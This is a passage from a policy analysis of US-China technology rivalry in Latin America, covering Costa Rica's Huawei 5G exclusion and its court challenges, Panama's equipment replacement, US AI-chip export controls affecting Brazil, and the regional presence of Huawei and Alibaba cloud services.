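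Costa Rica also had domestic reasons. Manuel Tovar, the trade minister, accused Huawei of "atypical and excessive pressure" to win contracts, according to Americas Quarterly's *U.S. Pressure on Huawei Reaches New Heights in Panama*. In *El ICE, atrapado por Huawei*, Ulibarri, a former editor of the newspaper La Nación, writes that the decree also responded to the concerns of American investors in high-tech industries. American pressure probably mattered, but the public evidence for it is much weaker than in Chile, where the officials involved have themselves described the warnings.

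### The lawsuits

China's embassy warned that the decree might breach the two countries' free trade and investment agreements, as reported in Centroamérica360's *China presiona a Costa Rica para incluir a sus empresas*. Huawei took its case to the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court in October 2023 and lost. The judges left it to the ordinary courts to decide whether the technical requirements were justified, according to Centroamérica360's *Sala de lo Constitucional de Costa Rica rechaza recurso de empresa china*.

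A union representing workers at the Costa Rican Electricity Institute (ICE), the state-owned electricity and telecom company, had more success. At the union's request, an administrative court provisionally suspended the exclusion and ordered ICE to pause its 5G tenders, as Cenerva's *Court suspends regulation excluding Huawei from 5G* describes. The order had blocked ICE's tender for seven months when the Constitutional Chamber upheld the decree, according to Centroamérica360's *Fallo judicial respalda reglamento de ciberseguridad para el 5G en Costa Rica*. The judges found that the decree discriminated against no company and violated neither the constitution nor any treaty.

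The government then won in the administrative courts too. A judge rejected the union's request because there was no evidence that the decree would hurt ICE financially, Centroamérica360 reported. The court also refused for a second time to suspend the decree for Huawei, which had not shown that it had suffered real harm, according to Centroamérica360's *Empresa china Huawei sufre nueva derrota legal en batalla por 5G*. Most of these rulings were about the government's powers or proof of harm. In the one exception, according to USAGM, the US government's international broadcasting agency, a court threw out Huawei's suit against the ministry because the company threatened national security.

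### What ICE bought, and what it cost

ICE chose Ericsson to supply its 5G radios and core for $98 million. Samsung and Nokia appealed, but the comptroller general upheld the award in July 2026, as Murillo reports in *Contraloría resuelve recursos de licitación 5G del ICE, mantiene adjudicación a Ericsson* (2026). In the same decision, the comptroller annulled a separate award for the transport network, which carries data between the antennas and the core, because the winner's price broke the tender rules. ICE then picked the local representative of the American company Cisco. León reports in *Contraloría rechaza apelación contra adjudicación de partidas para red 5G del ICE* (2026) that a rival appealed again and lost. At the start of November, ICE still had to formalise the contract.

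ICE waited 34 months after the decree for a final decision on its radios. The union's injunction accounts for at least seven of those months. Appeals by losing bidders took up some of the rest, and those could have happened even if Huawei had been allowed to compete. The exclusion clearly caused some delay, but less than the full 34 months.

The extra cost is harder to estimate, because Huawei made no bid to compare with Ericsson's. At the 30 to 40% discount the Atlantic Council reports for Huawei, a $98 million network would have cost $59 million to $69 million, so the exclusion would have cost ICE $29 million to $39 million. The true figure could be much lower, since three large companies were already competing for the contract. The estimate also excludes what private operators spend on replacing 4G equipment. INFOCOM complained that the government had published no estimate, whereas the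 United States had calculated the cost of its own restrictions, allowed ten years for replacement and helped to pay for it.

The decree did not end ICE's dependence on Huawei, which began in 2009 with a contract for a 3G network. According to Ulibarri, ICE later fined Huawei for breaking its obligations but accepted payment in more equipment, which deepened the dependence. The current problem is home internet. In 2016 ICE equipped its exchanges with Huawei machines that send light down the fibre to customers' homes, where a terminal converts it back into a usable signal. When ICE asked whether it could use other brands of terminal, Huawei would not guarantee that they would work, according to letters described in La Nación's *ICE buscó abrir su red de fibra óptica a otras marcas*.

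ICE concluded that buying more from Huawei was the only safe choice. In November 2026 it was close to ordering $7.45 million worth of Huawei terminals for the first year, with an option to extend the contract for five more years. La Nación's *Se avecina otra millonaria contratación a dedo* reports that ICE invited only one group of suppliers to bid.

| Part of ICE's network | Supplier | Does the decree bar Huawei? |
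|---|---|---|
| 5G radios and core | Ericsson | Yes |
| 5G transport | Cisco, through a local firm | Yes |
| 3G and 4G | Huawei has been a major supplier | Only where the equipment also serves 5G |
| Home fibre | Huawei | No |

It is hard to see why Huawei equipment would be too dangerous for 5G but safe in the fibre network that connects homes and offices. Ulibarri, who supports the decree, raises the same objection. Cost probably explains the difference. ICE was buying a new 5G network anyway, so excluding Huawei from it was fairly cheap, while replacing a working fibre network would be expensive and bring customers no obvious benefit.

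### Visas

The United States has also penalised Costa Ricans. In February 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised in San José to help punish officials who worked with foreign actors that threatened the country's cybersecurity. Within weeks, the United States revoked the visas of several legislators who had opposed the 5G decree. Óscar Arias, a former president who had opened diplomatic relations with China in 2007, also lost his visa.

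Washington has generally not explained these decisions in public, so it is impossible to say that all of the cases concern Huawei. At the end of September 2026 the embassy denied rumours that the State Department had revoked the visas of serving officials, according to Q Costa Rica's *U.S. Embassy in Costa Rica refutes rumors regarding visa revocations* (2026). The embassy has repeatedly declined to discuss the cancelled visas of legislators and Supreme Court magistrates, according to La Nación's *Embajada de EE. UU. no habló sobre cancelación de visas*.

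The visa measures cannot explain the decree, which was already about 18 months old when they were imposed, but they might discourage legislators from trying to repeal it. In Chile, by contrast, the United States used the same penalty while a Chinese project was still under review.

### Panama: 13 sites and a city rule

American pressure on Panama was more open. Rubio visited in February 2025, after President Donald Trump had threatened to take back the Panama Canal, and Panama soon announced that it would leave the Belt and Road. It was the first Latin American country to do so. Americas Quarterly calls it the first country anywhere, but Italy had left in 2023. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth followed in April and signed an agreement on cyber cooperation and rotating deployments of American troops. Shortly afterwards, the mayor of Panama City announced that the municipality would not buy technology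 from countries outside the Budapest Convention. This rule is broader than Costa Rica's, which is limited to 5G, but it binds only one city government.

In mid-2025 the US embassy announced that it and Panama's Ministry of Public Security would replace Huawei equipment at 13 sites. The United States was to pay $8 million, or about $600,000 a site. President José Raúl Mulino objected that only Panama's government could make such announcements. China's ambassador, Xu Xueyuan, accepted that old facilities need updating but called the publicity "political propaganda". Neither opposed the replacement itself in these remarks.

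The project is small next to Huawei's business. Evan Ellis, a China specialist at the US Army War College, called it a "drop in the bucket". Huawei's revenue in the Americas was about $4.9 billion in 2024, roughly 600 times the US spending in Panama. Huawei has had its regional headquarters in Panama City since 2011, and Newsroom Panama's *The Intersection of Panama and Huawei Involves Several Key Points* (June 2026) still described its presence there as deep.

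Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much Huawei equipment remains in Panama, because operators generally don't have to disclose what they use. Americas Quarterly reports that Cable & Wireless, a US-based company, owns nearly all the cell towers, that the share of Huawei equipment in its network is unclear, and that Huawei will not be eligible for its 5G contract. Interconnected counts no Huawei cloud data-centre zones in Panama, but customers there can still rent Huawei servers in Mexico or Chile, even if operators replace radio masts in Panama.

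China may have retaliated against Panama for siding with Washington. *EE.UU. afirma que China castiga a Panamá por fallo en concesión* (Jiménez, 2026) reports the US ambassador's claim that inspections of Panamanian-flagged ships in China rose by 400% after Panama's Supreme Court struck down a Hong Kong company's concession for two canal ports. China denied retaliating. The ports matter far more to Beijing than 13 radio sites do, so the inspections are weak evidence of how China would respond to a ban on Huawei.

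By August 2026 the United States was asking governments across the Americas to replace equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies (Cruz, *¿Estados Unidos vs Huawei?*, 2026). China's embassy in Panama called the American accusations "technobullying" (La Estrella de Panamá, *China acusa a Estados Unidos de 'tecnobullying' por señalamientos contra empresas tecnológicas*, 2026). It argued that a product's safety should be judged on facts and technology (the Chinese state outlet China.org.cn, *La comida también puede espiar*, 2026). That is a reasonable standard, and independent testing would be one way to meet it. In 2024 Huawei promised to open a cybersecurity and transparency centre in Panama, but it had not built one by mid-2025.

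### Why some governments excluded Huawei

*5G securitization in Latin America* (Ho, 2025), a master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, compares Brazil, Ecuador and Costa Rica. In "securitization", politicians persuade an audience to treat an issue as a threat that justifies unusual measures. The thesis examines why the American attempt to securitize Huawei worked in some countries and failed in others, looking at each country's trade, investment, loans, ideology and recent events.

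The thesis concludes that trade and investment mattered, and that political ideology alone did not decide the outcome. Brazil sells so much to China that its government stayed pragmatic, while Costa Rica's weaker economic ties to China helped the American campaign succeed. The thesis is less clear about debt. Ho finds that loans were not a significant factor overall, but attributes Ecuador's more balanced policy to what it owed China. Both could be true if debt mattered only in Ecuador, but that conclusion would be based on one country.

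The thesis has too few cases to tell its explanations apart, with three cases and at least five possible causes. For example, Brazil trades heavily with China, but about half of its 3G and 4G networks also run on Huawei equipment, according to the United States Institute of Peace. A ban would have been expensive there even if Brazil had sold China nothing. Parsifal D'Sola, who wrote the institute's study, similarly says that Panama's small network is much easier to change than Mexico's or Colombia's. After AT&T bought two Mexican operators, it took Huawei equipment out of sensitive areas near the border and reused it elsewhere in the country.

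Other cases fit the thesis only partly. Chile withdrew the cable concession despite its exports to China, and Panama's case suggests that the threats available to Washington matter as much as Chinese purchases. The evidence fits the finding on ideology better. In a March 2026 letter released by the Office of Rep. Hudson (2026), 14 members of Congress complained to Rubio that Huawei was still gaining market share in Argentina, whose president is one of Trump's closest allies in the region.

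Ho's bibliography includes wider comparisons from other regions, such as Calcara (2023) on European reactions to Huawei and Lee, Han and Zhu (2022) on American allies in Asia. Krolikowski and Hall (2023), also listed there, describe policy on Huawei in Japan, Britain and Germany as "non-decision decisions", a phrase that would also fit Chile's open-ended review of the Hong Kong cable. To test Ho's explanation properly, researchers would need to compare most Latin American governments on their existing Huawei equipment and dependence on the United States, as well as their trade with China.

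### From phone networks to AI

The security argument also applies to AI, and is probably stronger there, because a cloud provider that runs a model handles readable text. For both telecom and AI, the main worry is what Beijing could order a company to do. On November 24, 2026, Panamá América's *Golpe judicial a Huawei en EE. UU* (2026) reported that a New York jury had convicted Huawei on ten counts of fraud, theft of trade secrets and violating sanctions on Iran. The verdict is a good reason to be careful in business with Huawei, but none of the convictions was for spying on customers through their networks.

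The treaty test would work less well for AI. Panama City's rule could already stop the municipality from renting a Huawei server. But if a Panamanian company ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines and sold the service to the city, the supplier would be Panamanian and could pass. The test also would not cover access to the city's data, which is the main difference between the two arrangements. A Chinese cloud provider could see that data, but the developer of the downloaded model could not.

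Radio networks, cloud services, AI models and AI accelerators differ most in how hard they are to replace. To change a radio network, an operator has to send crews to hundreds of sites while keeping the phones working. A cloud customer can copy its data to another provider and move its programs over, which may take weeks or months if they rely on the first provider's own tools. Switching models can be as simple as sending the text to a different address and checking that the answers are still good enough. AI accelerators are closer to radio networks, because the buyer pays up front and has to adapt software written for one company's chips before it will run on another's. A government that only rents cloud services or models can therefore wait for evidence of a problem before it bans a supplier, provided that it keeps copies of its data and avoids tools that work with only one provider.

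Costa Rica could also reject Huawei without buying an American network, because it could still choose Swedish, Finnish and possibly South Korean radios. In cloud services and AI accelerators, the strongest alternatives to Chinese companies are nearly all American. A country that applied Costa Rica's rule to AI would reduce its exposure to China mainly by depending more on the United States.

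## American chip export controls and the offer of American AI

Since November 19, 2026, Brazilian companies have needed an American licence to order Nvidia's best AI accelerators, which companies in Chile or Mexico can usually order without one. Brazil is the only Latin American country among the five that the United States lists as having a high risk of chips being diverted to China, as Lucas reported in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco* (2026). The Trump administration is tightening these controls while also trying to sell complete packages of American AI abroad.

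### What a buyer needs today

Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but American law still covers them because their design and production use American technology. The current requirements come mainly from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. The seller usually applies for the export licence and must answer four questions about the order.

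1. Is the chip advanced enough? The controls cover accelerators above a set performance level and the servers that contain them. Nvidia's leading data-centre chips are all above it.
2. Which country will it go to? BIS requires a licence for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and for older groups of countries that include arms-embargoed ones such as Cuba and Nicaragua.
3. Who owns the buyer? A company needs a licence anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.
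4. Who will use the computing? The sale needs a licence if the seller knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to such companies.

BIS sets that volume at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, its main AI chip in 2023, has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Those would need roughly 1.3 megawatts with cooling, so a small data centre in Chile could exceed the limit with one large Chinese customer. BIS counts connected data centres together if they work as one, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

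The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally use a Latin American data centre to rent Nvidia chips that it could not have bought. Under the new rule, data centres need a licence to rent Chinese companies computing power above a set limit. Those that already exceed the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get one. BIS exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network.

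| Buyer | Location | Licence for advanced Nvidia chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Chilean company with local customers | Chile | No |
| Chilean company renting over 12 million TPP to Chinese firms | Chile | Yes, except for recommendation systems |
| Chinese company's subsidiary | Anywhere in the region | Yes |
| Brazilian company or public laboratory | Brazil | Yes |
| American company with few Chinese customers | Brazil | No, if the required reports are filed |
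| Any company | Cuba or Nicaragua | Yes |

Pérez points out in *Brasil es la primera víctima inesperada del escándalo de Nvidia* (2026) that a Brazilian company needs the licence even if the chips never leave Brazil. An American competitor building in Brazil can avoid it by reporting monthly on the equipment, its processing power and who receives it. Queiroz argues in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (2026) that this puts Brazilian investors at a disadvantage in their own country. That seems right, although BIS has not imposed a ban and could still approve most applications.

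The rule could also affect a public supercomputer for Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing. The government plans to spend about R$1 billion to expand the country's AI computing, and the machine may need thousands of accelerators. Queiroz finds it ironic that a project meant to reduce Brazil's dependence on foreign computing may need American permission.

### Why Brazil is on the list

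According to Queiroz, BIS says that all five countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, but it identifies no Brazilian company and describes no case in Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that Brazil was most likely included because of the data centre for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, at the port of Pecém. This is plausible, but ByteDance already needed a licence to buy advanced chips in any country, so adding Brazil to the list would matter for Pecém mainly if a Brazilian company bought the chips.

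Politics may also have played a part. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). In Brazil, it helped revive the dispute between Trump and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva after three weeks of relative calm, according to *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump* (Galão, 2026). This doesn't prove that Washington was punishing Lula, since Singapore, which has good relations with the United States, is on the same list.

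On November 17, Lula's government was still assessing the rule's effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, so BIS could still change it. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the list. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions as well as tighter chip controls, which gives Brazil's neighbours a reason to monitor their own data centres.

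### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three tiers. The first tier was the United States and 18 close allies, none of them in Latin America. The third was Macau and the countries under arms embargoes, including Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Every other Latin American country was in the second tier, even Mexico, despite its free trade agreement with the United States.

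Each second-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would have presumed approval for licences until a country reached its cap and refused them afterwards, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A government could double its cap by signing a technology security agreement with Washington.

The exemptions mattered as much as the cap. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s' worth of chips a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap. Large cloud companies from first-tier countries could apply for a general authorisation to put up to 7% of their AI computing in any one second-tier country, also outside its cap. American companies with this authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States. Trusted companies from second-tier countries could apply for a national authorisation,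 which allowed up to 320,000 H100s' worth of chips in one country by the end of 2027.

### The cap in megawatts

Dividing the cap by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips allowed, and multiplying that number by the power per chip gives their electricity demand. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. The newer B200 draws more power but performs far more computation. The table adds an assumed 30% for cooling and other losses.

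| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| Chips within the cap | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| Maximum server power per chip (kW) | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| Total power with cooling (MW) | 83 | 51 |

In October 2025, OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy announced plans for Stargate Argentina, a data centre of up to 500 megawatts. At full size, it would have needed six to ten times as many chips as the US export cap for Argentina allowed.

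Even with the exemptions, the rule would probably have prevented any one company from filling the 500-megawatt site in Argentina with B200s by the end of 2027, though several companies together might have managed it. To put 500 megawatts there under the 7% limit, an American company would have needed about 7,100 megawatts of AI computing worldwide. ABI Research's estimate for all hyperscalers together in 2025 was 6,700 megawatts. A national authorisation would have covered only about 330 megawatts of B200s.

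The Diffusion Rule's cap would hardly have mattered for most of the region. Hristova counts a total of 202 megawatts of hyperscale data centre capacity in Latin America in 2025, and only part of that ran AI. Brazil, Mexico or Argentina could have reached the cap with one very large project, but countries like Uruguay or Costa Rica were unlikely to come close. Small Brazilian buyers would have been better off under the rule than they are now, because the current licence requirement appears to have no exemption for small orders.

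### From the withdrawal to the new rule

The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, 48 hours before most of it would have taken effect, and called its requirements "burdensome", according to the risk-analysis company Kharon. It promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed options including a stricter worldwide system, deals with individual countries, and new controls on Southeast Asia and other smuggling hotspots. The November 2026 rule is closest to the last option.

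BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, but the text stayed in the regulations, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in early 2026. This made little difference to most Latin American buyers. The requirements that still applied covered certain groups of countries, as well as companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Brazil was not in any of those groups, so a Brazilian company could buy freely until November 2026.

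Meanwhile, Washington relaxed its policy on selling chips to China itself. Chinese buyers still need a licence for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, but under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security judges each application separately instead of presuming that it will refuse. Trump had said that the US government would receive 25% of the revenue. The looser policy makes it harder to argue that an H200 in Brazil is dangerous simply because it might end up in China.

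The November rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, it left in place a part that applies American controls on foreign-made chips to every destination in the world. This lets BIS regulate a shipment from Taiwan to São Paulo that never enters the United States.

### Chinese subsidiaries and Ascend chips

The headquarters rule dates from November 2023. It prevents a Chinese company from avoiding the controls by buying chips through a subsidiary in a country such as Chile or Mexico. Huawei's regional cloud business, for example, could not order H100s through its Chilean company, even though Chile is not on any restricted list.

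The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule left some sellers unsure whether this older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did, according to Wise (2026), of the law firm Crowell & Moring. One anonymous source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap in the meantime, Quartz (2026) reported. Quartz gives no figure for Latin America. Nvidia said the guidance did not affect it because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter.

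The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips is aimed instead at people who use Chinese accelerators. BIS issued it in May 2025, when it announced that it was dropping the Diffusion Rule. The guidance presumes that Huawei broke American law in making certain Ascend chips, because they probably depend on American software or manufacturing equipment and Huawei had no licence. Anyone who knowingly buys or uses such a chip could then be breaking the law too. TechRound reported that the warning applied to use anywhere in the world. BIS soon removed the reference to worldwide use from its announcement but kept the guidance.

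A Latin American bank with dollar accounts and American software has good reason to take the BIS warning about Ascend chips seriously. A government ministry with few American suppliers has less to fear, unless Washington responds with sanctions or cancelled visas, as it did in Chile. BIS does not appear to have penalised any Ascend user in the region, but its guidance may still make companies hesitate before renting Ascend computing from Huawei.

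### Smuggling through the region

The public evidence that smugglers send chips to China through Latin America is thin. In May 2026 the American AI company Anthropic published a report on how Chinese laboratories had nearly caught up with American ones. It attributed their progress partly to smuggled chips, rented computing outside American controls, and copied outputs of American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants Washington to preserve the American lead, so it had an interest in making this argument.

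At the Web Summit technology conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 2026, Marcio Aguiar, Nvidia's head of Latin America, rejected the idea that the region was a smuggling route. But he described some odd orders, according to Central News Agency's *AI War Spreads to Latin America* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Companies appeared in countries where Nvidia had never done business and wanted to buy large quantities of chips. Nvidia asked what the chips were for, where the data centre was and whether there were documents to prove it, and refused to sell if the answers were unsatisfactory.

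Nvidia has an interest in denying that its chips are smuggled. Its checks also work best on companies that order from it directly, and a smuggler could buy from a server maker or reseller instead. But Aguiar's account does not show that anyone smuggled chips through Latin America, and some of the suspicious orders came from other regions.

Chinese companies also had less need to smuggle chips while they could legally rent them. That has changed since November, so smuggling through the region might increase. To measure how many accelerators are resold, investigators would need to compare the number each country imports with the number running in its data centres, but nobody publishes reliable figures for either.

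### The American offer

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that must include hardware with cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. A government could in principle buy a complete system from one group, much as it can from Huawei. In February 2026 the State Department added a purchasing service.

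The order gives the selected packages priority access to existing American agencies but does not create a dedicated fund. The Export-Import Bank can lend to a foreign buyer or guarantee a loan, the Development Finance Corporation can invest or insure against political risks, and the Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies. These tools could make a large project cheaper, but each agency still has to approve the deal. No completed package in Latin America appears to have been announced by early December 2026.

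The packages also have to comply with export controls. If a Brazilian company owned the data centre, its accelerators would need a licence, whereas an American owner could use the exemption. The controls therefore favour deals in which an American company keeps ownership and rents out the computing. Such deals would suit a government that wants AI services quickly but do little for one that wants to own its infrastructure.

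Pax Silica is a diplomatic group and sells nothing itself. Its members work together on minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure to reduce their dependence on vulnerable supply chains. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, counts seven founding members in December 2025 and 25 signatories of the group's main declaration by August 2026. It also counts 35 signatories of a separate statement on AI opportunity. That statement commits governments to favouring growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

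Argentina and Costa Rica have joined Pax Silica, but it is less clear whether Chile and Panama have. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed the group, announced that all four would sign that week, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). But the membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), published on June 25, includes only Argentina and Costa Rica from Latin America. That list has 21 members, four fewer than ITIF counted in August, so Chile and Panama may have signed later. Brazil and Mexico are not on the list either.

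Membership does not seem to make chips easier to get. Singapore was a founding member, yet BIS put it on the same list as Brazil. Argentina and Costa Rica can buy chips without a country-based licence, but so can Uruguay and Colombia, which were not on The National's list. Joining may bring investment or goodwill in Washington, but there is little evidence so far that it has brought AI infrastructure to Latin America.

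### Whether controls push buyers towards China

In 2025 American chip and cloud companies warned that tight export limits would send their customers to Chinese suppliers, according to TechRound. The argument is reasonable, since buyers who cannot get a licence, or who fear losing access later, may look elsewhere. But the companies were lobbying against limits on their own sales, and their claim depends on China having enough good AI chips to sell.

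That condition is doubtful. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that China's leading AI developers complain of a shortage of computing power. Every Ascend chip Huawei sends to Latin America is one fewer for customers in China. Huawei could still decide that a foothold in the region is worth sending them, but it seems unlikely to replace Nvidia on a large scale soon.

Latin America's recent history also suggests that controls have not been the main obstacle. Outside the embargoed countries, local companies with no Chinese owner could buy advanced chips without a licence until November 2026, yet the region had at most a few per cent of the world's AI capacity. Fear of future limits may have discouraged some investors. Cost and infrastructure are better explanations, and Brazil designed its Redata programme to attract data centres by reducing their costs. Rhodium considers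 energy supply and transmission the core constraints on AI data centres outside China, but its global analysis does not measure how much each factor matters in individual Latin American countries.

There is a stronger case that American controls push Latin American customers towards Chinese AI models than towards Chinese chips. Rhodium argues that the chip controls encouraged Chinese developers to concentrate on cheap open-weight models, which need less computing power. American limits on access to closed models have made open-weight models more appealing, because nobody can revoke a downloaded copy. A Brazilian company could respond to the chip rule by running a Chinese model on its existing Nvidia servers, which would increase China's influence over software even if Huawei sold no Ascend chips.

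Brazil's supercomputer will be a better test of the claim about hardware. If BIS grants a licence quickly, the rule will have added some paperwork and delay. If it refuses or takes too long, the laboratory could rent from an American company, settle for chips below the controlled level, or ask Huawei for an offer. Turning to Huawei would support the American companies' warning only if Huawei could deliver enough accelerators at a price the laboratory can afford.

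## Huawei and Alibaba: Chinese cloud and AI chips in the region

On November 30, 2026, Huawei began renting its newest AI accelerators to customers outside China. Latin American companies can now use them, but probably only by sending requests to machines in China. Huawei runs its ordinary cloud services from twelve data centres in five Latin American countries. Alibaba opened its first two data centres in Brazil in August 2026. That month, the US State Department urged governments across the Americas to drop Huawei and five other Chinese suppliers, but it did not mention Alibaba.

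### Twelve data centres in five countries

Huawei had nine data centres in the region in 2024 and twelve by September 2026, in Mexico, Brazil, Chile, Peru and Argentina. Cueva reports that it plans a second one in Argentina, so Argentina has one now and the other four countries have eleven, or nearly three each on average. Providers like to have two or three sites close together so that customers can keep their systems running if one fails.

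Huawei's wide coverage matters most in Peru and Argentina, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google had no full cloud regions at the start of 2026. A Peruvian bank that wanted to store its records in Peru with a large foreign cloud provider had few alternatives to Huawei.

Banks and financial technology firms are Huawei Cloud's main corporate customers in the region. Pablo Juanes Roig, a Huawei vice-president, said that demand was also strong in retail and logistics and that the cloud business was growing by 50% a year. Codelco, Chile's state-owned copper company, is also a customer.

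More than 200 companies in the region rent AI models from Huawei, and half of them each use over 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) a day, according to Cueva. Together, the companies use at least a billion tokens a day. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that one of its servers, with eight Nvidia chips, could write about 14,800 tokens a second, or nearly 1.3 billion a day. A few such servers could probably handle the minimum that Huawei's figures imply. Actual use may be much higher, but the twelve data centres are not evidence of a large AI business.

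### Price, service and training

Huawei offers a 30% discount on GLM, a family of Chinese language models, and Cueva reports that the latest version can cut a company's operating costs by 60 to 80%. If that saving includes the discount, a customer would pay 20 to 40% of its old bill with the discount and 29 to 57% without it. Most of the saving would therefore come from the model's low cost, and a customer might get much of it by running the same model on another company's servers.

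Huawei's other advantage is the bundled offer, which can include finance, equipment, training and political partnership, according to Jili (2026) in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*. In Kenya, China's Export-Import Bank lent the government money for a Huawei surveillance system after the 2013 attack on the Westgate shopping mall. The arrangement was fast and convenient, but the haste weakened competition and public scrutiny.

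Jili's examples are mostly African and concern police cameras, so they apply only partly to the cloud in Latin America. Governments need loans to build surveillance networks, but cloud customers such as banks can rent servers by the month, so service and training probably matter more to them than financing. Engineers who have learned one provider's tools, whether Huawei's or Amazon's, will find it easier to stay with that provider.

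Huawei can win business without displacing an American provider, because 88% of companies in the region already use more than one cloud, according to Cueva. A retailer can keep its accounts on Microsoft's servers and rent a cheap language model from Huawei. Using both also limits Huawei's power over the retailer, which already has another supplier and staff who know how to use that supplier's services.

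### Mexico and the trade review

Huawei opened its cloud in Mexico several years before its American rivals had full regions there. Microsoft and Google opened theirs in Querétaro in 2024, and Amazon followed in January 2025. Alibaba opened a Mexican region the next month. Mexican companies can now choose among at least five large providers with local servers, so Huawei has less of an advantage from arriving early than it once did.

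Washington has more economic leverage over Mexico than over any other country in the region. More than 80% of Mexico's goods exports go to the United States, and the North American trade agreement came up for its first joint review in July 2026. If any of the three member governments refuses to extend the agreement for another 16 years, all three have to review it every year. The United States could demand limits on Chinese cloud companies as a condition of agreeing to the extension.

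No such demand about cloud services appears to be public, so it is too early to count Mexico as a case of pressure through the trade review. The newsletter writer boz, in *Five ways AI impacts geopolitical risk in Latin America*, expects US governments to press the region more aggressively to choose between the United States and China. Mexico would find it hard to refuse outright. It could more easily keep Chinese providers out of sensitive government systems and let private companies decide.

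### Where the Ascend 950 chips are

Mark Chen, the president of Huawei Cloud Latin America, said in June 2026 that the new Ascend 950 chip family was "still in the early stages" of deployment in China, Patrick reported. Huawei had put the first of these chips on sale there in March. Alibaba and ByteDance were among the buyers, and DeepSeek was running its latest models on the chips. Huawei was studying whether to install them in Latin America.

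In September Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 cloud service would open in China on September 30 and abroad on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) confirmed that Huawei kept to that timetable. But Huawei could serve overseas customers from machines in China, and it does not appear to have announced any Ascend 950 site in Latin America.

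The best evidence for local hardware is *Brasil, Chile, México y Colombia los cuatro países para nuevas inversiones* (2026), a report by the Chilean technology site TransMedia that names Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia as locations for new Huawei data centres with Ascend 950DT chips. This is one report about future investment, and Colombia would be a new location for Huawei's cloud. As of early December 2026, customers in the region most likely reach the Ascend 950 remotely. Huawei could have older Ascend chips in its local data centres, since Chen was talking about the newest ones. It is unclear which chips run the models that its 200 regional customers rent, or where those chips are.

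The Ascend 950 service runs on clusters of 1,024 chips that work as one machine. Huawei says a full cluster can reach up to 1 exaflop (a million trillion operations a second) in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 977 trillion operations a second per chip. Multiplying that by eight bits gives each chip a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 7,800, about half that of Nvidia's H100. A full cluster would have the processing power of about 500 H100s if software used both kinds of chip equally well.

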